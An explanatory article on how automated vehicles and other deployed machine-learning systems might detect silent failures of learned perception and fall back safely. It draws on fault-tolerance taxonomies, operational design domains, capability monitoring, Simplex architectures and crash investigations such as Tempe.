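# Can a deployed AI model detect when it is out of its depth and hand over control safely? Lessons from fail-operational and self-adaptive vehicles

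## What fail-operational systems and adaptation loops are, and why a learned model strains them

A fail-operational system keeps delivering its function after one of its parts has broken. A self-adaptive system collects data about its own condition while it runs and changes its behaviour in response. Automotive engineers combine the two ideas in automated vehicles because a car at speed cannot simply switch off and because, in the more automated ones, nobody on board has to be ready to drive. The combination also appeals to people who deploy machine-learning models in jobs where errors hurt people. The model would work while it is competent and pass control to something simpler or to a person when it is not, but most of the difficulty is in detecting when it is no longer competent.

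A fault is easy to detect when a part breaks outright. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) describes Safe Halt, an emergency system that the German research project UNICAR*agil* developed for driverless vehicles. During normal driving, the main software produces both a trajectory to follow now and an emergency path that ends at a preselected stopping place. If, for example, a lidar (a laser range sensor) loses power and the main software can no longer drive safely, a selector reads the health status of the subsystems and switches to the emergency path. The car slows along that path and stops, while a separate obstacle detector adjusts the car's speed to avoid a collision.

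On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night. The car's lidar, radar and eleven cameras were all working. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. At each switch it discarded her tracking history, so it predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. A problem with data recording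 could have triggered a disengagement and an audible alert, but the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

A silent failure is a wrong output that comes with no error signal and no drop in reported confidence. The Tempe crash only partly fits this definition, because people wrote the rule that discarded the tracking history, and a monitor could in principle have caught the flickering classification. Kidd and Spivey (2025), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, give a clearer example in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk in the dark. All three cars used cameras to trigger emergency braking, and two also had radar. In some trials the mannequin wore black clothing with reflective strips at the joints and limbs, which help human drivers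 recognise a moving person. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 never slowed for the mannequin with strips, whatever the street lighting, although both slowed for it in plain black under some of the lighting conditions. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in every trial but one.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have taken the strips for separate segments rather than one person. They measured the cars' speed, not the software's internal confidence, so their trials show that the cars failed to brake but not whether the software registered low confidence. A dead camera doesn't explain the failure, because the same cars braked for a different outfit.

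### The adaptation loop

The standard design for a self-managing system came from data centres. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM argued that large computing systems were becoming too complex for administrators to install, tune and repair by hand. They proposed pairing each managed element, such as a database, printer or server, with an autonomic manager. The manager runs four functions in a cycle (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) around a shared store of knowledge. This cycle is usually called the MAPE-K loop, after the initials.

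*Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues, 2021) explains what each function does. The knowledge consists of models of the software's architecture, its goals, and how well different configurations are likely to perform. Monitoring updates those models with data on the software and its surroundings. Analysis checks the current state against the goals, for instance whether response time has stayed under two seconds. Planning selects changes that would make the system meet its goals again, using either a simple rule that ties an action to a condition or a search for the sequence of actions with the highest expected value. Execution makes the changes, which can be delicate when the system has to keep running.

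Kephart and Chess illustrate the cycle with an accounting system upgrade that introduces five new software modules. Minutes after installation, regression tests, which rerun known tasks and check the answers, find faulty output in three of the modules, and the system reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses log files and a map of module dependencies to find the source of the fault, and sends a report to a developer. The repair depends on tests that can distinguish wrong totals from right ones.

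Researchers on self-adaptive software describe the same split. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) distinguishes a managed subsystem, which does the work that users want, from a managing subsystem, which contains the feedback loop. Keeping them apart lets engineers maintain and change each without rebuilding the other. A deployed AI model belongs to the managed side, while the monitor and the logic that triggers a fallback belong to the managing side. Weyns and colleagues report that engineers also use machine learning on the managing side, to detect faults or to narrow down the possible adaptations. A learned monitor can be wrong without any visible sign of error, just like the model it monitors.

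*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) reviews two ways vehicle researchers have adopted the loop. Carré runs MAPE-K loops in parallel with the driving functions and adds higher-level loops to manage those loops, though the demonstration is a simple simulation that affects only the car's speed control. Törngren and colleagues use a supervisor that switches between normal and degraded driving. Nolte and colleagues object that this is too crude because the supervisor can't influence ordinary driving decisions. For example, a car with a weak rear sensor can keep driving if it avoids changing lanes. They want that kind of adjustment, and also a redundant fallback layer for critical errors, because a tactical decision can take seconds and some errors need a faster response.

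Industry has moved the same way. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) report in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that the robotaxi company Zoox has a "robot monitor" that tracks the overall health of the vehicle's hardware and software, and that Waymo applies comparable principles.

### What a vehicle can know about itself

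The terms used for the monitoring half of the loop sound psychological, but none of them involves consciousness. Nolte and colleagues define a system's self-representation as the set of explicit internal models of its own properties. For a car, these include its shape, its dynamics, its hardware and software architecture, and its capabilities, each with a performance measure. Self-perception means processing data to generate knowledge about the system's internal state. The data can come from internal sensors, such as a temperature probe, or from outward-facing ones, such as a camera whose image reveals a dirty lens. Self-awareness requires both self-representation and self-perception. Nolte and colleagues base their account of it on NASA work on aircraft and spacecraft that track their internal state and surroundings, assess their present capabilities and project them into the future.

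They also give a compact formal account of what self-perception is for. Let *A* be the set of all actions open to the vehicle by design. The surroundings rule some of them out, because they would risk a collision; call what remains *A*_env. The vehicle's own condition rules out others, because it lacks the capability to perform them safely; call what remains *A*_int. The vehicle may choose only from the overlap:

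*A*_adm = *A*_env ∩ *A*_int

In their example, an automated car with no rear sensor coverage approaches an intersection, planning to go straight. Lane changes drop out of *A*_int, but this barely affects the mission because the car can still observe every arm of the junction and the cyclist beside it. This is successful graceful degradation, a planned step down to a reduced but still safe function.

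When a perception model fails silently, both sets in the same formula are wrong. *A*_env is too large because it doesn't account for the pedestrian. *A*_int is also too large because the self-representation still lists pedestrian detection as an intact capability. Self-perception is the safeguard that should shrink *A*_int when *A*_env becomes unreliable, but it receives no information about the failure.

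### Degrees of surviving a fault

Stolte and colleagues surveyed the automotive literature and found that some authors use "fail-operational" to mean full function after a fault, while others mean just enough function to reach a safe stop. Their taxonomy resolves the ambiguity with four criteria: whether a fault is present, whether the system can hold a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still delivers its specified function, and whether its performance is at least nominal, meaning the level expected of a fault-free system.

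| Regime | Fault present? | Safe state? | Function delivered? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

In their notation, *f* is a combination of faults and *o*(*f*) is the system's operability under those faults. Operability is 1 if the system is safe and delivers its function, 0 if it is safe but does not deliver it, and −1 otherwise. When *o*(*f*) = 1, the system is fail-operational if its available performance *p*_a(*f*) is at least the nominal performance *p*_nom, and fail-degraded if it is lower. A combustion engine's limp-home mode is fail-degraded because it lets a driver finish a trip, but only at reduced speed.

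Their steering example shows why the system boundary matters. In a steer-by-wire car, no mechanical column connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, push on the same steering rack, and a control unit divides the required torque between them. If motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism forces it into a torque-free state. Motor A no longer steers, but it is fail-safe because that state is well defined. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can cover the full torque range the application requires, and fail-degraded if B covers less than that but enough to drive safely.

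A regime therefore applies to a system only *under a particular fault combination*, and a label for the whole system is wrong if even one combination is not covered. An engineer would have to know every possible combination to assign such a label, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least". They also question whether the faults of real complex systems are discrete and countable at all. When they published the scheme, no manufacturer had yet validated it in series development.

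### Who takes over

Who or what performs a fallback depends on the vehicle's level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). Its *J3016* (2016) defines the fallback as the response after a system failure that affects driving, or on leaving the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions under which engineers designed the system to work, including types of road, weather, times of day and geographic area.

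At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises throughout and is always the fallback. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), and the person at the wheel may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that alerts the driver when traffic clears or a snowstorm begins. SAE has since clarified that a Level 3 system may perform some of the fallback itself, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports. At Level 4 the system is its own fallback and must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a suitable place.

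A "minimal risk condition" may be less safe than the term suggests. Stolte and colleagues point out that a draft of the standard ISO 21448 equates it with a safe state, whereas the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two. Under the ISO/TR 4804 definition, the condition is the state the vehicle ends up in after its safety mechanisms have acted, and the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

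Under SAE's definition, a system failure or an exit from the ODD triggers the fallback. Neither had happened to the Tempe car, which was on a mapped test route, on a dry road and within its speed limit, and Uber had placed no restriction on night driving. The human operator, who was the designated fallback, was watching a television show on a phone. The system gave no alert when it began to suppress braking, so nothing prompted the operator to look up until 0.2 seconds before impact.

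### Where the learned model does not fit

In classical fault tolerance, a fault, such as a broken wire or a coding mistake, puts the system into a wrong state, which then leads to a failure, the loss of the intended behaviour. Engineers catch the wrong state before it causes a failure by checking it against a specification. For example, a steering controller can compare the commanded angle with the measured one. A learned perception model can't be checked this way. Its specification would be something like "detect every pedestrian", and checking that on the road requires already knowing where the pedestrians are, which is the information the model is supposed to provide.

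Schubert and colleagues met this problem while planning monitors for prototype Level 4 vehicles. For a pedestrian on a crosswalk, a safety engineer will want to track the probability that the perception system misses the person, but nobody can measure it directly while the car is driving. The specialists who build the perception function can offer only proxies: uncertainty estimates, for example from several models run side by side, and outside factors known to affect perception, such as time of day, weather and vehicle speed. A proxy is useful to the extent that it changes with the error rate, and that has to be shown separately for each one.

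The two main automotive safety standards reflect the same distinction. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed lidar. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when everything works as built but the specification was insufficient or the technology reached its limits. An example is a working camera system that misses a mannequin in reflective strips. Stolte and colleagues place their taxonomy under ISO 26262. They assume that the specification is sufficient and that technological limitations are fully accounted for, and they leave the extension to ISO 21448 for future work.

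The taxonomy presumes that a fault-free system can always maintain a safe state. If no component has a fault, *f* is the empty set, so the taxonomy, strictly applied, would rate a car with a silently failing perception model as "operational" until it collided. The authors are open about this restriction, so it is not an error. But using the fail-operational vocabulary for a learned model doesn't mean that the guarantees also apply.

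Redundancy, the other classical remedy, is not enough by itself. When three computers vote on an output, two will outvote a third that has a damaged chip, but if all three run the same model, they will agree on the same mistake.

Evidence from cars on the road suggests that self-perception is hard even for problems that should be easier to detect than a misread pedestrian, such as glare washing out a camera image. When Tesla began moving to camera-only perception in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras were degraded. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's supervised driving system met glare, airborne obscurants or similar conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the impaired visibility or did not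 warn the driver until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a further stage of investigation but not a finding of a defect. Nine crashes also cannot show how often the software works, since successful warnings rarely reach a regulator.

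The classical approach can handle weaknesses that somebody has already found. If a model cannot recognise a person in reflective strips, engineers can call that defect a fault, add it to the list and design a response. Uber did something close to this after Tempe, when it changed the software to keep an object's tracking history through a reclassification. But the list must be reasonably complete before the car drives, and a learned model has no parts list from which to compile it. Before the trials, few people would have thought to include clothing that makes pedestrians *more* visible. Engineers would need a description of the inputs on which the model is accurate enough for its use, called its model scope. The ODD does not provide this, since the mannequin in strips was within the ODD, crossing the road at a crosswalk.

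## Specifying what the model is competent to do

A monitor needs a reference to check against. For a steering motor, this can be a torque range on a data sheet. For a learned perception model, the ideal reference would be its model scope, the set of inputs it gets right. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call this purely theoretical, because defining it would require knowing both the correct answer and the model's answer for every possible input. Engineers therefore use approximations, which can describe the conditions around the vehicle or what the vehicle must be able to do. Several research groups have tried to link the two.

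### Conditions written as attributes

Specifying competence usually starts with the operational design domain (ODD). The ISO 34503 standard gives manufacturers a common format for it, with three top-level categories: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard also separates the ODD, where the vehicle is capable of operating, from the target operational domain, where somebody wants it to operate. A robotaxi company's target domain may include snow, for example, long before its vehicles can drive in it.

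*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the ODD as a subset of the operational domain, specified by a collection of statements over attributes. In the simplest case, if *x* is a list of attribute values (rainfall, speed limit, time of day) and *S*₁ to *S*ₘ are the statements, then

ODD = { *x* : *S*₁(*x*) and *S*₂(*x*) and … and *S*ₘ(*x*) are all true }

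If the vehicle can measure the attributes, a monitor can check such a list with simple rules that engineers can verify in advance.

Vehicles can encounter traffic situations that the list does not cover. Nolte and colleagues (2020) describe an ODD as an attempt to treat an open world as a closed one under stated assumptions, any of which may be wrong. A smaller ODD reduces this risk but does not remove it, and a more complex one gives engineers more scenarios to consider. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a vehicle should also estimate how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them.

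### Skill graphs and ability graphs

An ODD lists conditions but not what the vehicle must do to cope with them. Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig have spent years specifying what the vehicle must be able to do, using what they call a skill graph. A manoeuvre or behaviour sits at the top. Arrows lead down to the skills it depends on, and from those to further skills, until the graph ends in reading sensors and operating actuators. The arrows never form a loop, so it is a directed acyclic graph.

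*A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) uses lane keeping as an example. The vehicle has to plan a path inside the lane boundaries, which requires it to perceive the course of the lane, estimate its position and angle relative to the lane, and estimate its own motion. It can perceive the lane from either imaging sensors or a digital map, in both cases combined with an estimate of where it is. It also has to control its sideways motion, normally by steering. The skill graph records alternatives as well as dependencies, so it shows that a car without a usable map may still be able to keep its lane.

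*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a skill from an ability. A skill is an activity the system must carry out to meet its goals, and an ability is how well the system can carry out that activity, given its internal properties and the current situation. Engineers build a skill graph during design, and it becomes an ability graph at runtime once they attach a performance measure to each node. Later papers from the group use "capability" for both skills and abilities.

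The example is an unmanned protective vehicle that follows road works along a motorway's hard shoulder at up to 10 km/h. A hazard analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals. One goal was to always keep a safe distance from the left lane marking, which separates the vehicle from moving traffic. The engineers turned this goal into a requirement that the vehicle visibly stay at least 0.28 m from the marking, and then into a requirement that the steering controller overshoot by at most 0.28 m. The controller depends on estimates of the distance and angle to the marking, so perception has to supply a measure of their uncertainty, such as the variance, and the monitor checks that this measure stays within a set range.

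This method's strength is that every threshold has a traceable reason, but it is weakest at perception. The 2017 paper also calls for a plausibility check to detect when the system has missed a lane marking. The controller's own signals reveal an overshoot, but a missed marking produces no signal, so the check needs a second source of information about where the marking is. The paper describes the search for meaningful metrics at each level of the graph as ongoing research.

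Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, built a runtime monitor of this kind for a UNICAR*agil* vehicle. Each node can be good, probably good, probably bad or bad. Experts write if-then rules that give a node's state for every combination of states below it. Software converts the rules into a Bayesian network, which computes a degree of belief in each state. With *B*₁ to *B*₄ as the beliefs in the four states, from good to bad, the monitor condenses them into one score:

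*b* = 0.5 + (*B*₁ + *wB*₂ − *wB*₃ − *B*₄) / 2, with *w* = 0.33

A node scores 1 if it is certainly good, about 0.67 if it is certainly in the "probably good" state, and 0 if it is certainly bad.

The test replayed recorded driving data, altered where necessary to simulate faults. The vehicle was travelling at 50 km/h and could either follow its set speed or stop. When one of its four electric motors failed, the score for "accelerate" fell from 90% to about 63%, and the score for following the set speed was about 54%. When the position estimate also became noisy, as can happen when buildings block satellite signals, that second score fell as low as 34%. Stopping scored much higher throughout, since it needs no acceleration and the hydraulic brakes still worked. With a cut-off of 50%, which the paper suggests as one option, the vehicle would then have to stop.

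The demonstration is modest. The paper assumes flawless brakes and control computers, and it warns against relying on expert intuition to supervise a released system. The monitor's inputs were signals such as voltages, error flags and the spread of a position filter, which are all easier to obtain than the error rate of a learned perception model.

A graph can also have gaps. Jatzkowski and colleagues report that experts forget crucial skills or dependencies and struggle to keep the graphs consistent when the ODD changes. To address this, they use a knowledge base that links elements of a road scene to the skills needed to handle them. When a user adds an element to the ODD, software adds the linked skills to a base graph that experts drew by hand. This connects the ODD to the graph, but the result is correct only if the knowledge base is correct and complete. *How to Drive* (2024) noted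 that no available graph covered all the abilities a vehicle needs to operate safely on public roads.

### Domains that shrink at runtime

If the ODD determines which skills a vehicle needs, losing a skill should shrink the ODD. Ian Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo introduced this idea in 2018 as the "restricted operational domain". In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the vehicle store a representation of its ODD and update it during operation to match its current capabilities. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a sensor failure that shortens the detection range. In the resulting degraded mode, the vehicle can still drive, and perhaps finish its trip, but only in the part of the ODD where the shorter range is enough.

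In Colwell's architecture, health monitors report to a manager that works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to weakened brakes. The vehicle can lower its maximum speed or increase its distance from other traffic, and it falls back on a minimal risk manoeuvre if no adjusted domain is available. A car at 50 km/h that can decelerate at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres once the brakes act. At 4 m/s² it needs 24 metres, so to stop within the original 12 it would have to drive at about 35 km/h. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a general shift from treating the ODD as a static description to using it as an input for runtime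 monitoring and fallback decisions.

A restricted domain limits where and how fast a vehicle may drive. Within those limits, the vehicle must still decide what to do in the next few seconds, choosing only actions that both its surroundings and its own condition allow (*A*_adm = *A*_env ∩ *A*_int). Nolte and colleagues take their notation from Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. A vehicle in state *s* may take action *a* only if the resulting state *s*′ lies in the safe part of the state space.

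Their car with no rear sensor coverage keeps most of its options at the junction, where a cyclist is riding beside it:

| Manoeuvre | In *A*_env? | In *A*_int? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn left behind the vehicle ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn right without waiting for the cyclist | No, possible collision | Yes | No |
| Stop gently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
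| Brake hard | Yes | No, a vehicle may be close behind | No |

In the last row, the car cannot detect a vehicle behind it, so nothing in its picture of its surroundings rules out hard braking. *A*_int still rules it out, because the self-representation records that the rear is not covered. A second automated car at the same junction cannot perceive anything to its left, which hides one arm of the junction, so its only admissible action is to stop. The effect of losing a capability therefore depends on the situation as well as on the size of the loss.

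This protection works only for gaps that are on record, and the example assumes that all algorithms perform as intended.

### Choosing what to measure

To keep *A*_int up to date, the vehicle must measure its own performance. In 2026 Schubert and colleagues described a process for choosing which quantities to measure, which they had developed in autotech.agil, a German project with around 40 institutions. They call these quantities performance indicators and look for them in two ways.

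Safety engineers work from the top down, starting with a hazard and a safety requirement and asking which quantity would show whether the requirement holds. The experts who build a function work from the bottom up, starting with the ways it can fail. A camera-based function can fail because of direct sunlight, dirt or a plastic bag over the lens, or overheating. The experts might propose a temperature reading and a flag that signals when the function is impaired. A processing unit that fails completely cannot report anything, so separate hardware may have to monitor its regular "heartbeat" signal.

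The team collects the proposals in a shared log, merges duplicates and checks whether the vehicle's architecture can supply the information each one calls for. If it can't, the vehicle has to drive without it.

In the crosswalk example, the two directions do not meet because the safety engineers ask for the probability of a missed pedestrian, and the function experts can offer only proxies for it. The monitor needs P(miss | this scene), but a set of proxy readings *z* gives, at best, P(miss | *z*), an average over all the scenes that share those readings. A miss rate of 1% at night could mean a 1% chance of missing each pedestrian, or it could mean that the system always misses one kind of pedestrian who makes up 1% of the total. An analyst estimating the total risk of a fleet can treat these cases as equal, but a monitor has to distinguish them because it must decide about the person in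 front of the car.

The reflective-strip trials look like the second case, since some of the successes differed from the failures only in the mannequin's outfit. A monitor that measured only light and speed would have rated both situations equally safe. To tell them apart, it would need an indicator that responds to the image itself, such as an uncertainty estimate.

Choosing indicators also does not determine when the vehicle should act on them. Schubert and colleagues excluded the choice of thresholds from their process, and they found no easy way to derive from that process what the vehicle should do when an indicator falls.

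### Why an ODD does not bound a learned model

Work on automated landing shows how far a written ODD can diverge from a model's training data. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, published a set of runway images, most of them synthetic, for training models to detect runways during approach. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for this task with four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings.
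- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The runway is fully visible.
- The landing takes place in clear daylight without adverse weather.

The cone consists of ranges for six quantities. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4° to either side, and banked no more than 10°. Few ODDs for road vehicles could be this precise.

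Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the cone. Dario and colleagues could not check weather or lighting because the dataset doesn't record them, so at most 64% of the images meet all four conditions. They removed the other images before training their detector, so the figure measures a mismatch between the ODD and the dataset, not a model failure. But a team that skipped this check would have trained its model on one domain and monitored it against another. Even with those images removed, the ODD was not a good guide to the model's limits. In a later test, more than three-quarters of the images that the detector got wrong were inside the cone.

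Specialists also draw the cone differently. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the dataset's ODD because the earlier version led to unrealistic landings. The revised cone allows only 3° to either side, but a bank of up to 30° in the farthest part of the approach. An aircraft 5 km out and banked at 20° is inside this ODD but outside the one that Dario and colleagues used. Even when everyone uses the same cone, an aircraft near the edge can be inside it in one image source and outside it in another, because the runway's position differs slightly between sources. *LARD 2.0* adds a tolerance band around the cone to deal with this.

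An ODD is a set of attribute values, while a vision model's scope is a set of images, so drafting the ODD more carefully would not close the gap between them. An ODD monitor can check only whether an image's attributes are permitted. If the model is right about one image and wrong about another with the same attributes, no ODD written in those attributes can accept the first and reject the second.

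Engineers could add the feature that distinguishes the two images, such as reflective clothing, as a new attribute, but they would first have to discover that it matters. The vehicle would then have to detect the clothing, possibly with the same perception system that misses the person wearing it. Dario and colleagues add that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain.

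### What a usable statement contains

The ODD is still worth writing because it keeps the model out of conditions it wasn't designed for. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* argues that such a statement should cover the system's tasks, the parts of the environment it will interact with and the scenarios that may result, including changes during operation such as the onset of heavy rain. A monitor can use the statement only if the vehicle can measure every attribute in it, and the limits need a margin for measurement error. The statement should also list the abilities that each manoeuvre requires, the minimum performance of each ability, the safety requirement behind that minimum, and the restrictions that apply when performance falls below it.

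A learned component needs further entries that identify the exact version of the model and its training data, and give the model's measured error rate in different parts of the ODD. Each proxy needs a threshold and evidence that it tracks this model's errors. Two models trained for the same task have different scopes, so this evidence is no longer valid once engineers retrain the model, even if the ODD and the skill graph stay the same.

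Even a complete statement of this kind cannot capture errors on inputs that look ordinary by every listed attribute and proxy. If the test data include examples of these errors, testing can estimate how often they occur, but it cannot predict which input will cause the next one.

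## Arranging the model, the monitor and the fallback

No specification can list every input that a learned model will get wrong, so some errors will happen on the road. The car's response then depends on the other components around the model and how engineers have connected them. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements, the moments when automated driving ended during supervised tests. Faults accounted for 14% of them, and 69% came from functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of functions that worked as built.

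All the designs can be compared using the same error. A pedestrian is walking ahead in the car's lane, and the car's main perception model, which is learned, does not detect them. Every sensor and computer works, and the model reports no problem.

### Diverse channels that vote

One protection is to run several perception systems that use different algorithms, and preferably different sensors, and compare their outputs. Nolte and colleagues describe the extreme version, a car with diverse duplicates of everything from sensors to actuators, which uses majority voting to determine when to switch to a duplicate. Losing a part would hardly affect the car's behaviour, so it would need less information about its own condition, but it would still have to monitor the limits of its ODD. They think manufacturers are unlikely to build such a car because of the cost and the physical limits of sensors.

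Suppose the car has three diverse perception channels. If one misses the pedestrian, the other two outvote it and the car brakes. If two miss the pedestrian, the vote discards the only correct answer. Engineers could instead let any single channel stop the car, at the price of more false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that a channel misses a pedestrian, and *q* the probability that it reports one on an empty road. If the channels fail independently, the two rules compare as follows:

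| The car brakes if | Pedestrian missed | False alarm | Missed / false alarm when *p* = *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least two channels report a pedestrian | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ | 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ | 0.03% / 0.03% |
| any channel reports a pedestrian | *p*³ | 1 − (1 − *q*)³ | 0.0001% / 3% |

Diverse models may well fail together, in which case both rules miss more pedestrians than the formulas suggest.

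With only two channels, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement. Hanselaar and colleagues explain that neither channel measures the ground truth, so a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. Diverse channels also disagree constantly about things that don't matter, so a car that stopped for every difference would rarely complete a trip.

### A simple component with the last word

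The Simplex architecture pairs a simple, verified component with a complex one that performs well but cannot be verified, rather than taking a vote among equal components. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois set out the principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha's later paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates it with two sorting programs, one slow but verified and the other fast but liable to contain mistakes. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

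The example works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Steering and braking commands are harder to check, since there may be no way to determine whether a given command is the correct one. Simplex checks where the command would lead instead. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover. If the complex controller proposes command *u* in state *x*, and *f*(*x*, *u*) is the predicted next state, the rule is:

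use *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *R*; otherwise, switch to the simple controller

A poor command can pass this test if the simple controller could recover from the result. Engineers must also verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs in time. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the envelope where the secondary one can keep it stable.

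This arrangement is attractive for learned components because nobody has to verify the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority to situations where the safety conditions hold. However, a small *R* leaves the learned controller little freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their method provides several verified controllers, computes the recovery region for the current context and switches between controllers to enlarge it. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when the complex controller was a model trained to imitate example behaviour.

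Simplex in this form would not save the pedestrian, because it relies on the learned perception model to include the people near the car in the state *x*. If the pedestrian is missing from *x*, driving on at full speed looks recoverable.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the pattern to perception. Its simple component is a lidar-based algorithm that groups points by geometry, without learning. It does not classify objects, because avoiding a collision requires only knowing which space is occupied. That would remove one of the problems in the Tempe crash, where each new classification erased the woman's tracking history.

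The algorithm comes with a guarantee. It detects any obstacle whose height *y* and distance *x* satisfy

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar. An obstacle of height *y* is therefore certain to be detected once it is within (*y* − *b*)/*a*, and that distance, together with the car's braking ability, sets a maximum safe speed. If the distance were 40 metres, for example, a car that reacts in half a second and decelerates at 8 m/s² could travel at up to about 78 km/h.

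In the pedestrian case, the lidar algorithm detects an obstacle that the learned model has missed, and the safety layer stops the car. Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on real sensor data and the whole arrangement in simulation with injected faults. The guarantee holds only under their stated constraints and covers only whether an obstacle exists. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, adds that the only response is a full stop, and that the design's caution can make the car perform much worse even when the learned model is right.

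### A supervisor, and monitoring inside the planner

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends Simplex from a pair of controllers to a pair of driving systems. The nominal channel drives the car through its own MAPE-K loop. The supervisor channel contains two more loops. One checks the nominal channel and decides when to switch. The other is a simpler driving system that only has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and it runs continuously so that it is ready to take over. The supervisor has some sensors of its own and can send a regular "live signal" to the nominal channel. If the signal disappears, the nominal channel stops the car safely.

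The supervisor checks two kinds of constraint. Internal constraints concern the health of the nominal channel, such as error flags or a gap between the planned and actual trajectory. The missed pedestrian violates none of these, because the car is following its plan exactly. External constraints concern the traffic situation. If *m* is what the supervisor has observed of the surroundings, the estimated risk over the next Δ*t* seconds must stay below a limit:

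*R̂*(*m*, Δ*t*) < *R*_max

If the supervisor's sensors detect the pedestrian, the estimate exceeds the limit, and the supervisor takes over unless the nominal channel has already begun a safety manoeuvre. The outcome depends on whether the supervisor's perception is right when the model's is wrong, which Törngren and colleagues leave open. They have the supervisor handle broken hardware and programming mistakes in the nominal channel, but say the channel's performance limitations need further investigation. They suggest that simpler, more defensive perception might catch some missed objects, but that its false alarms could create new hazards.

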